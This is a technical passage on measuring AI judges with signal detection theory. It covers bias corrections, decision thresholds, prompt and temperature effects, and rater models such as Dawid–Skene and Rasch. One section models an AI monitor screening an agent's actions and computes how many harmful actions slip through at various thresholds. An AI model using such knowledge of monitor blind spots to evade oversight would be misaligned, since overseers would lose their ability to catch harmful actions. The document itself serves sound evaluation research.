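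The method works better when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. Its classifier correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so H − F was 0.84. The estimate still assumes that these rates hold for all 65,704 pairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

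Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's pass rate on all the answers and subtracts the judge's average error on a random labelled sample, without dividing by H − F. If judge A passes 65% of all answers, and passes 65% of a sample in which humans find 50% good, its average error is 15 points and the estimate is 65 − 15, or 50%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the humans' pass rate in the sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled answers and on the sample. The fraction depends on how informative the judge is. For a useless judge it is zero, so the estimate uses only the human labels.

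Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be for accept-or-reject verdicts. Their formulas give the following margins for judge A, with a true pass rate of 50%, 200 labels on a random sample and 1,000 further AI verdicts.

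| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±12.7 points |
| PPI | ±7.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.1 points |

In this example, the 1,000 AI verdicts are worth about 60 extra human labels. Even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 80, because the judge is right only 75% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and the methods used labels for 10% of the pairs. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

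That is clearly better than Rogan–Gladen, but not clearly better than using the human labels alone. The ordinary formula gives a width of roughly 0.23 to 0.26 for the 41 to 49 labels by themselves, so the AI verdicts seem to have added little or nothing. We wouldn't expect them to add much, because H − F is between 0.14 and 0.46 for these judges.

For graded scores, Chen and colleagues suggest using the labelled sample to estimate which human score each AI grade corresponds to. In their simulations, estimating a separate value for each grade gave narrower intervals than fitting a straight line when the grades weren't evenly spaced.

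### When error rates don't carry over

PPI needs labeled answers with the same mix of good and bad as the answers it corrects. Suppose a developer measured judge A's average error on an old model with 80% good answers, found that it was zero, and applied that correction to a new model with 50% good answers. PPI would give an estimate of 65% for the new model. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 50%, because it uses H and F, which don't depend on the mix. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirms this advantage in simulations, assuming H and F stay the same.

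A judge's H and F often don't stay the same. The image judges' H and F changed when the answers came with explanations, and a new model may well explain its answers more fluently than an old one. According to *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), a judge's threshold also shifts when its context contains earlier audits and repairs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail, using a comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. For the judge Mistral Large, H − F was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen.

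| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 points | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

When both models share the same error rates, F cancels when we subtract one model's estimate from the other's, leaving the raw gap divided by H − F. Here, that is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. A shared correction can therefore never change which model wins. If the raw verdicts favor the wrong model, the correction widens that model's lead.

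PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead so much that the interval excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal and the judge's error rates looked similar for both, the shared correction still reported a clear lead for Qwen, while PPI++ correctly found no clear difference. Fiedler recommends reporting H − F for each model with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim if the values are low or differ between models.

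Jain and colleagues got better results by assuming that each judge's H and F are the same for all models. They fitted these rates together with every model's true pass rate. With human labels for five models, their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, less than half that of the four-vote veto. But they tested this on only one task, and most of the labelled models had similar pass rates.

PPI++ is the safest of these methods for a developer who can label a random sample of each model's answers. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the developer cannot get new labels and has good reason to think H and F have not changed.

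### Where should the criterion be?

All these corrections fix the pass rate but leave individual verdicts unchanged. If someone acts on each verdict, the judge's criterion must be set correctly.

Suppose accepting a bad answer costs C_A more than rejecting it, and rejecting a good answer costs C_R more than accepting it. The judge should accept an answer when the expected cost of doing so is lower, which means when

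(chance that it is good) × C_R > (chance that it is bad) × C_A

By Bayes' rule, those chances depend on how common good and bad answers are and on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often good answers than bad ones produce this amount of evidence. The judge should therefore accept when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = (share bad × C_A)/(share good × C_R)

With two normal curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint. The best criterion is therefore

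c = ln(β)/d′

When both kinds of error are equally serious and nine answers in ten are good, β is 1/9, and the criterion should be −1.43 for a judge with a d′ of 1.53. This is the value that gave the highest accuracy in the first section.

A judge can be right to be lenient. The feedback judge with a c of −1.21 would have the best possible criterion if accepting invalid feedback were about three times as bad as rejecting valid feedback. If the two errors were equally bad, the judge should accept even more feedback.

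Oversight usually calls for the opposite. Say an AI judge screens 10,000 actions by an AI agent, of which 100 are harmful. The judge either lets each action through or holds it for a person, who always decides correctly. Holding a harmless action wastes one unit of a reviewer's time, and letting a harmful one through is as bad as wasting 500 units. Then β is (0.01 × 500)/(0.99 × 1), or 5.05, and the best criterion for a d′ of 1.53 is +1.05.

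| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions held | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 100 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Judge A (c = −0.51) | 40 | 990 | 21,000 |
| Neutral criterion (c = 0) | 22 | 2,190 | 13,300 |
| Judge B (c = +0.51) | 10 | 3,960 | 9,000 |
| Best criterion (c = +1.05) | 3 | 6,070 | 7,800 |
| Hold everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Better judge (d′ = 3, c = +0.54) | 2 | 1,670 | 2,700 |

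The best policy for the original judge is correct on only 39% of the actions, while letting everything through is correct on 99% but costs six times as much. Even with the best criterion, this judge saves only about a fifth of the cost of reviewing everything, whereas doubling its discriminability would save nearly three-quarters.

The best criterion is sensitive to the inputs. If harmful actions were a hundred times rarer but just as damaging, it would be −1.95, and the judge would let 88% of harmful actions through. The strict criterion in the table also lies far out in the tail of the harmful curve, where the assumption of equal widths matters most and a developer needs many harmful examples to check the miss rate.

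Telling a judge how common bad outputs are may not move its criterion far enough. *Represented but misread* tested language models with prompts that put one category's share of the texts at either 20% or 80%. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two prompts. Base models, which have not yet been post-trained to act as assistants, shifted by only 6–51% of that amount.

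## Do prompts and temperature change what a judge can tell apart, or only its threshold?

An instruction that moves a judge's criterion could also make the judge better or worse at separating good answers from bad ones. *Represented but misread* tested this by having language models judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% changed the criterion, c, by 1.19 on average, and every shift went towards answering "AI". Discriminability, d′, changed by 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction. Reversing the order in which the prompt named the two options changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16.

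For a judge with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion, a change of 0.14 in d′ changes accuracy by only about two percentage points. But when the stated share changed, the 95% interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 of 72 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four. So these manipulations mostly move the threshold, but they also reorder some of the texts.

### Longer and stricter instructions

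In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten AI judges used reference answers to mark 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt, but the prompt did change the mix of errors. Incorrect answers marked correct made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt that included rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure. Switching from medium to low reasoning effort changed neither the accuracy nor the mix of errors.

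This looks like a shift in the criterion, but d′ may also have changed, because accuracy this close to 100% barely varies with d′. If half the answers were correct and accuracy was exactly 96.5% with both prompts, then c rose from −0.32 to −0.02 and d′ fell from 3.8 to 3.6. If d′ had stayed at 3.8, accuracy with the long prompt would have been 97.1%, less than a point higher. Also, for 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed and their majority verdict became the label, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would count as a correct verdict.

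*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges a strict safety rubric and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, and at least 99% of those changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". A more lenient threshold could produce this pattern with or without a change in discriminability. For example, a judge that passes 50% of good answers and 10% of bad ones under a strict rubric has a d′ of 1.28. Under a lenient rubric, it might pass 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, or 70% and 50%. If half the answers are good, 30% of the verdicts change in either case, all of them from fail to pass. But d′ rises to 1.81 in the first case and falls to 0.52 in the second, and telling the two cases apart requires trusted labels.

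Labels don't help much if the judge almost never makes one kind of error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five AI overseers checked recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how an assistant had reached them. More detail made the overseers more suspicious, and they rejected 60% of sound recommendations, up from 39%. The criterion clearly shifted, but these data can't show whether d′ changed. Although the calculated d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, the overseers caught every flawed recommendation when given the detailed accounts, so that term in the calculation relies on the log-linear correction and depends on the number of verdicts.

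### System prompts and refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) ran a much larger experiment on prompts and refusals in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They sent safe and unsafe requests to 13 models under 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They treated refusal as the detection of an unsafe request, so a hit is the refusal of an unsafe request, a false alarm is the refusal of a safe one, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

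The prompts fell into eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt only named the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), an explicit one specified when to apply it, and the third kind added instructions for doubtful cases.

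To compare the effects, Gupta and Tanwisuth used partial η²:

partial η² = SS(effect) / [SS(effect) + SS(error)]

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. SS(effect) is the variation between the averages of, say, the eight prompt families. SS(error) is the variation left after accounting for model, family and clarity. A partial η² of 0.286 for prompt family therefore means that family explains 28.6% of the variation not due to model or clarity.

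| | Partial η² for c | Partial η² for d′ | Difference in c | Difference in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 | 0.25 (answer v. refuse) | 0.21 (answer v. evidence) |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 | 0.14 (vague v. fallback) | 0.06 (explicit v. fallback) |

For prompt family, the first two columns make the contrast between the effects on c and d′ look larger than it is. Partial η² compares each effect with the leftover variation in the same measure, and d′ has twice the sampling error of c because it is the difference between two z-values, while c is half their sum. In standard deviations of evidence, the families differed by up to 0.25 in c and by 0.21 in d′, so the two effects were similar in size.

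The better evidence for the paper's conclusion is that all 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts, while d′ was higher in some models and lower in others. The result for clarity is also more convincing, because the change in d′ was small in absolute terms and not statistically significant.

It is less certain that clarity itself made the models refuse more. In seven of the eight families, including the one meant to encourage direct answers, some prompts with fallback rules told the model to refuse certain requests. The extra refusals may simply come from those instructions.

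These findings have several limits when applied to judges. Deciding whether to refuse a request differs from grading an answer. A model that recognises a dangerous request but asks a question or offers safer help counts as not having refused, and clarifying questions made up about a third of the responses. The ten open-weight models received 850 requests, but the three frontier models received 28 to 30 each, and only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe. Repeating the analysis on those 28 requests, or on the ten open-weight models alone, gave the same pattern. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the responses. One human rater checked 105 of them, all from the frontier models, and agreed with the final label on 72.

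### Temperature changes more than the threshold

In experiments on people, researchers shift the criterion by changing the rewards for each kind of response. Temperature might seem to do the same for a language model. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) analysed 224,000 answers that four small open-weight models gave to factual questions at seven temperatures. As evidence, it used the model's confidence in its own answer, taken as the average log-probability of the words in that answer, and it measured how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The models did not assess anyone else's answers.

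A first analysis, published in March 2026, covered 168,000 of these answers, from three of the models. Higher temperatures moved the criterion, but they also raised measured sensitivity while accuracy fell. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the area under the ROC curve grew from 0.75 at the lowest temperature to 0.86 at the highest. The model's knowledge had not increased, but temperature changes which answers a model gives, so each setting produced a different set of answers to assess. Many of the additional wrong answers were presumably improbable, and their low confidence made them easy to tell from right answers.

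Prompts didn't change only the threshold in that analysis either. A prompt to be cautious moved the criterion c by at most 0.11, but it also lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25 and made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% and 11% of the questions.

The labels later turned out to be faulty because the automatic scorer often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With a better scorer, which closed roughly half of the gap to human marking, Cacioli found that accuracy still fell as temperature rose, but confidence stayed about equally informative in three of the four models. It became clearly more informative only in the base version of Llama 3, so the claim that temperature raises sensitivity now has clear support from just one model. The retest was not exact, since it used a different measure and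 compared only temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0.

A judge that grades someone else's answer is given the same text at every temperature. If it gives its verdict without reasoning first, temperature only adds randomness to the choice between "accept" and "reject". Suppose that judge A accepts 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones at temperature 0, and that its log-odds of accepting vary with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. At temperature 1 it would accept 83% and 42%. Its d′ would fall from 1.53 to 1.16, and its c would move from −0.51 to −0.39. The judge would look less able to tell good answers from bad, and less lenient, although its log-odds for every answer were unchanged. If it reasons before the verdict, temperature also changes the reasoning, and therefore the evidence on which the verdict is based.

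### When the two curves have different widths

The usual formula for d′ assumes equally wide curves, so the value it gives can also change when only the threshold has moved. Suppose the evidence from bad answers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence from good answers has mean 1.7 and standard deviation 1.25. The spread could be wider for good answers if some are obviously good and others are hard to recognise. The table shows the same judge with three thresholds.

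| Evidence needed to accept | H | F | c | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 50% | −0.68 | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 71% | 16% | +0.22 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 41% | 2% | +1.12 | 1.76 | 1.50 |

Neither curve has moved between the first and last rows, but a researcher who compared only those rows would conclude that a stricter prompt had improved the judge's discriminability by 0.4.

Plotting z(H) against z(F), as for the graded scale in the previous section, reveals the problem. The resulting line, called a z-ROC, has a slope, s, of 0.8 here instead of 1. Its intercept, the value of z(H) where z(F) is zero, is 1.36. The measure in the last column uses both:

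d_a = intercept × √[2/(1 + s²)]

d_a is the distance between the centres of the two curves, divided by the root mean square of their widths. When s is 1, d_a equals d′.

The formulas for c and d′ also give the size of the false change. Each rise of 1 in c changes d′ by 2(1 − s)/(1 + s), which is 0.22 for a slope of 0.8. With the partly corrected labels, Cacioli found slopes from 0.78 to 1.18 on the main set of questions, so a stricter threshold would appear to improve some models and harm others. Unequal widths of that size can't explain the differences between prompt families that Gupta and Tanwisuth found, because those families differed by at most 0.25 in c, which would produce a false change in d′ of only about 0.06. *Represented but misread* avoids the problem by calculating d′ from the area under the ROC curve of the models' log-odds, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

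Slopes are hard to estimate reliably. The March analysis gave slopes between 0.52 and 0.84, all below 1. The later method gave 0.81 to 1.18 even with the old, faulty labels, so the labels explain little of the difference. A likelier reason is that the two analyses grouped the confidence scores differently.

A researcher also needs at least three points to test the model, because two points always lie on some straight line. Getting these points from an accept-or-reject judge by using a lenient, a neutral and a strict prompt assumes that the prompts move only the threshold, which is what the researcher is trying to test. Graded ratings or log-odds avoid this assumption because they give several points for each prompt.

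### What is noise if the judge always repeats itself?

In the original theory, a listener who hears the same tone twice may register different amounts of evidence. A language model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same output every time, so it has almost no noise of this kind. Its d′ is still finite because answers vary within both the good and the bad group.

For an AI judge, "noise" can mean variation between answers, between wordings of the prompt or between samples from the same prompt. Suppose the judge's evidence differs by 2 units on average between good and bad answers, with standard deviations of 1 between answers, 0.5 between wordings and 0.5 between samples. If the three sources are independent, a single verdict has a d′ of 2/√1.5, or 1.63. Averaging the evidence over many samples raises d′ to 1.79. Averaging over many wordings as well raises it to 2, but no further, because the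 variation between answers remains.

Rerunning a judge that rarely changes its decisions therefore adds little information. The overseers in *Beyond Accuracy* judged each case three times. The two Claude models changed their decision between runs in about 1% of cases, and MiniMax M2.5 did so in 17%. For the Claude models, three runs on 19 tasks provide little more information than 19 observations, and the study rightly uses the task as the unit when estimating error.

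The spread between answers also sets the unit of c. For one version of OLMo 3 in *Represented but misread*, raising the stated share of AI texts added about 1.2 to the log-odds of answering "AI", both before and after post-training. But post-training made the log-odds vary more between texts, so the same shift equalled 3.3 standard deviations before post-training and only 2.0 after it. A researcher who saw only the verdicts would think the model had become less responsive to the stated share.

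### What counts as a threshold change

Moving the cut-off on scores a judge has already given always changes only the threshold, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. No instruction is guaranteed to change only the threshold. Stating how common each kind of answer is comes close, at least in the authorship task. Swapping the order of the options came close there too, but in *Fragile Preferences* the direction of the position bias depended on how good the options were, which a fixed threshold can't explain. Longer and stricter instructions clearly move the threshold, but their effect on d′ is still unclear, including for the strict prompt Usami and colleagues tested. Changing the temperature should not count as a threshold change.

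A shift in c can also come from a preference for one answer word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most of the models said yes too rarely. The researchers then reversed the question, asking, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant approving its use. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent caution was mainly a preference for answering "No". The other twelve remained cautious under both wordings. Researchers could check judges the same way by asking whether an answer is wrong as well as whether it is right.

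Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion by adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations and then training the model to imitate the result. They report no significant change in sensitivity after this training, but this is a weak standard because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real change. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model rates damaged buildings, instead counts a change as a pure criterion shift if c moves by more than 0.10 and d′ by no more than 0.10. This rule is better, but it doesn't account for the uncertainty in both estimates.

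An equivalence test would require the whole 90% confidence interval for the change in d′ to lie within the limit. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, with a d′ of 1.53 and a neutral criterion, a limit of ±0.10 requires about 2,100 good and 2,100 bad answers for each prompt, even if the observed change is zero. A limit of ±0.25 requires about 340 of each. Using the same answers with both prompts lowers these numbers, because much of the variation between answers then cancels out, and graded ratings lower them further.

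A convincing experiment would have judges grade the same answers under lenient, neutral and strict prompts, with several wordings of each. It would collect graded ratings or log-odds, so that each prompt has its own ROC curve. If the prompts move only the threshold, the curves will coincide. The labels would have to come from a source other than the judges, and enough answers would have to be difficult that H and F stay away from 0 and 1. Before looking at the results, the researchers would set the largest change in d′ they are willing to ignore. Of the experiments above, *Represented but misread* comes nearest because it has graded evidence and known labels, but it didn't test for equivalence, and its models were identifying authors rather than grading answers.

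## What can be learned about human and AI raters without trusted labels?

Calculating d′ and c requires trusted labels, which are often missing or too expensive. If several judges grade the same answers, a researcher can instead estimate d′ and c from the judges' agreements and disagreements. This works only if the judges' mistakes are independent.

### Error rates from disagreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true answers. For judges that accept or reject answers, the unknowns are the share of good answers and each judge's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F.

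Judge C, which accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, joins judges A and B from the first section. All three grade the same 100 answers, half of them good. If their errors are independent, the verdicts should fall into the patterns below. The researcher sees only the first two columns.

| Judges that accept | Answers | Chance of being good, first estimate | Chance of being good, final estimate |
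|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 22 | 99% | 98% |
| A and B | 7 | 82% | 77% |
| A and C | 18 | 86% | 80% |
| B and C | 3 | 86% | 80% |
| A only | 18 | 14% | 20% |
| B only | 3 | 14% | 20% |
| C only | 7 | 18% | 23% |
| None | 22 | 1% | 2% |

The method needs a starting guess, such as the majority vote, which labels 50 of these answers good. Judge A accepts 47 of those 50 and 18 of the other 50, so its first estimated acceptance rates are 94% for good answers and 36% for bad ones. The same calculation gives 64% and 6% for B, and 86% and 14% for C.

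The next step uses these rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be good. With the first estimates, a good answer has a 4.7% chance of being accepted by A alone (0.94 × 0.36 × 0.14), and a bad one has a 29.1% chance (0.36 × 0.94 × 0.86). Since half the answers seem to be good, an answer that only A accepts has a 14% chance of being good. The 18 such answers then count as 2.5 good answers and 15.5 bad ones.

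Recounting every judge's verdicts with these fractions gives new rates, which give new chances, and the process repeats. After one round, A's rates are 91% and 39%. They eventually settle at the true values, 90% and 40%, and the rates for B and C also settle at their true values. For tasks with more than two categories, each judge gets a table of error rates with a column for each true category, as in Toloka's *crowdkit* implementation.

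Stopping at the majority vote would have overstated every judge's ability. Judge A's d′ would be 1.91 instead of 1.53, because A's own votes helped decide which answers counted as good. Treating one judge's ratings as the truth causes a different error. Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

The method works because judges who can tell good answers from bad agree more often than their pass rates alone would produce. If their errors are independent, the covariance between the verdicts of judges 1 and 2 is

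θ(1 − θ)(H₁ − F₁)(H₂ − F₂)

where θ is the share of good answers. For judges that accept answers at random, H equals F, so the covariance is zero and their agreement earns them no credit.

The researcher needs at least three judges, because two provide only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, while three provide seven for seven. Even with three judges, swapping "good" and "bad" gives a second solution that fits equally well, so the researcher has to assume that the judges are better than chance overall.

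### When judges share errors

If we replace B with an exact copy of A, the two always agree, and in the only solution that fits the data, both are error-free. The estimated share of good answers becomes 65%, A's pass rate, although the true share is 50%. Judge C is the best of the three, with a d′ of 1.68, but its estimated d′ drops to 0.86 because every correct disagreement with the copies counts as an error.

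Collecting more answers would not help, and because the statistical model fits these data perfectly, checking its fit would not reveal the problem. Adding a fourth judge makes it possible to test for correlation between judges that the model doesn't explain, but four copies of A would also pass that test.

This also matters for real judges that are not copies. They may share training data or all accept the same wrong answers because the explanations are persuasive. Human annotators have the same problem. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) warns that ratings can be highly reliable because several raters agree on a biased assessment.

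Some shared errors arise because certain answers are misleading or hard to judge. Welinder, Branson, Belongie and Perona (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, allowed for this by treating annotators as noisy, biased detectors. In their model, each image produces the same evidence for everyone, but annotators differ in how noisily they see it, how they weigh its features and what threshold they compare the result with. Errors then have to be independent only among annotators looking at the same evidence, a weaker assumption than Dawid and Skene's.

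For example, suppose good and bad answers differ by 2 units of evidence on average, and answers of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 1. A careful annotator whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 has a d′ of 1.79, and a careless one whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 has a d′ of 1.11. As with averaging over prompt wordings, averaging over many annotators can't raise d′ above 2.

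### Graded ratings

With a five-grade scale, Dawid and Skene's method needs eight numbers per judge, four for how it grades good answers and four for bad ones. Lawrence DeCarlo's latent-class version of signal detection theory, which he applied to essay grading, needs only five. Each judge has one d′ and four thresholds, and gives an answer at least grade k with probability

Φ(d′ − tₖ) if it is good, and Φ(−tₖ) if it is bad,

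where tₖ is the threshold's distance above the centre of the bad curve. The true class of each answer remains unknown, and the fit estimates it along with the judges' parameters. With only two grades, this is Dawid and Skene's model in different units. With more grades it needs less data, but it assumes equally wide curves, and it still assumes that judges err independently within each class.

*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* also gives each annotator a discrimination parameter and thresholds, here for rating how racist a text is. It groups annotators with similar perspectives and scores each text separately for each group, so it doesn't assume that there is one right answer.

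### Severity in Rasch models

Educational testers more often use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989. It gives every answer a quality Q, every grading criterion a difficulty D and every judge a severity S:

log-odds of grade k rather than grade k − 1 = Q − D − S − τₖ

The step τₖ measures how hard it is to reach grade k. A judge whose severity is one unit higher has 63% lower odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring grades.

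This model can fix the earlier problem of two identical graders who looked different because their batches differed in quality. If some answers go to both graders, their grades on those answers will match, and the model will attribute the difference between batches to quality. Without overlap, either direct or through other graders, the model can't separate severity from quality, because raising one grader's severity and the quality of that grader's whole batch by the same amount would leave every prediction unchanged.

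The basic model has no parameter for discriminability. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the model assumes all judges are competent and differ only in how readily they pass students. The only possible sign that a judge is grading at random is a poor fit between its grades and the model's predictions.

The model also cannot show that a whole panel is lenient. Raising every severity and every quality by one unit leaves all the predictions unchanged, so severity is relative to the other judges or to some outside anchor. Dawid and Skene's model can estimate absolute leniency, but only by assuming that judges' errors are independent.

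Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a Rasch model to scores from 15 trained people who had rated news summaries for OpenAI on a seven-point scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also stood out for favouring the middle of the scale.

In the raw scores, T5 ranked highest among the AI systems. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above T5 and above the summaries written by people. This new ranking is uncertain because many summaries had only one rater, and because the researchers could not estimate a joint model and fitted each system separately. Each fit has its own zero point, so differences between systems may partly reflect differences between zero points.

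### Human and AI raters compared

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. But the correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges. A constant shift in a judge's scores doesn't change this correlation, so these judges differed far more in severity than in how well they ranked the essays.

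Correcting each judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error therefore came from how the judges scored particular essays, or from mistakes in the human reference. Severity also changed between versions of a model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Two trained human raters scored each essay in a second set, written in English. Their average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale. The gap between the harshest and most lenient of 11 AI judges was 15–33% of the scale, depending on the essay prompt, and every AI judge was harsher than the humans on every prompt. The most lenient, Nova 2 Lite, scored essays about 12% of the scale lower than the humans did on average. A Rasch model fitted only to the AI scores would have made Nova look lenient.

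The AI judges were not far behind people at ranking these essays. Depending on the prompt, the scores from the best of them correlated with one human rater's at 0.51–0.69, while the two human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.62–0.77.

Other comparisons found smaller differences in severity. In *Judging the Judges: A Rasch Analysis of Human and Large Language Model Raters*, the AI matched a human expert's overall severity. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that AI raters varied less in severity than human raters did, but their scores separated students less consistently. With two tasks and two raters, the generalizability coefficient, which measures this consistency, was 0.71 for AI and 0.81 for people.

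The shared shift appears in hate speech ratings too. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) placed nine language models on a scale built from the ratings of more than 11,000 people. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person did. A scale built from the AI ratings alone put comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a correlation of 0.92). An AI-only panel can thus rank items well without revealing that the whole panel has a different threshold from people.

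Human and AI raters may also struggle with different items. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings of 1,600 summaries, then measured how far each summary's ratings differed from the Rasch predictions. With three human experts and the seven largest AI judges, the two groups' quality estimates correlated at 0.69, but their deviations correlated at only 0.09. Many more summaries were hard for AI judges than for people to rate on factual consistency with the source article, while people had more trouble with coherence.

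This supports putting both people and models on a panel, because they seem less likely to make the same mistakes. The evidence is indirect, though, because a large deviation shows that ratings are erratic but not which ones are wrong. The AI judges were also all small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

### Can one AI judge be its own panel?

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used several versions of one prompt in place of several raters. They changed the original prompt slightly by adding typos, line breaks or synonyms, then fitted a graded response model:

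probability of at least grade k = 1/(1 + e^(−a(Q − tₖ)))

Each prompt version has its own discrimination a and thresholds tₖ, while each answer has one quality Q. A change in the thresholds would be a shift in leniency, and a change in discrimination would mean the grades follow Q more or less closely.

The study tested seven AI judges and summarised each fit with two numbers. The first measures how much the spread of quality within each grade varies between prompt versions, and should be at most 0.10. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't due to estimation error, and should be at least 0.70. No judge met both standards on every criterion. On news summaries, GPT-4o met both for relevance, consistency and fluency, but not for coherence.

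Reliable scores can still fail to match human ones. For AI-generated images, the judges' marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation between their scores and human scores was near zero. The prompt versions all go to the same model and share its errors, so Q is whatever that model responds to. A high value of *a* means that the grades follow Q closely, even if Q has little to do with quality as people see it.

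*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* raises another objection, that reliability depends on the answers as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free labels. In simulations with a fixed error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

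The paper therefore objects to Choi and colleagues' claim that a reliability below 0.70 means a model lacks the basic ability to judge. A good judge could score below 0.70 if the answers were all of similar quality.

The trusted labels were far more informative. Claude accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. This gives a d′ of about 4.3 and a c of about −0.9, so Claude discriminates well but is lenient. The exact values are uncertain because the 0.1% represents about one error. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution more generally, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test results the standard methods were designed for.

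### Is it bias or quality?

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combined pairwise verdicts and graded scores in one statistical model, in which both depend on the same underlying ability of each language model. The pairwise part adds terms for position, answer length and a judge's affinity for its own family of models, while the graded part adds a term for severity. Unlike pairwise verdicts, graded scores can show that two answers are both bad.

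They fitted this to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench:

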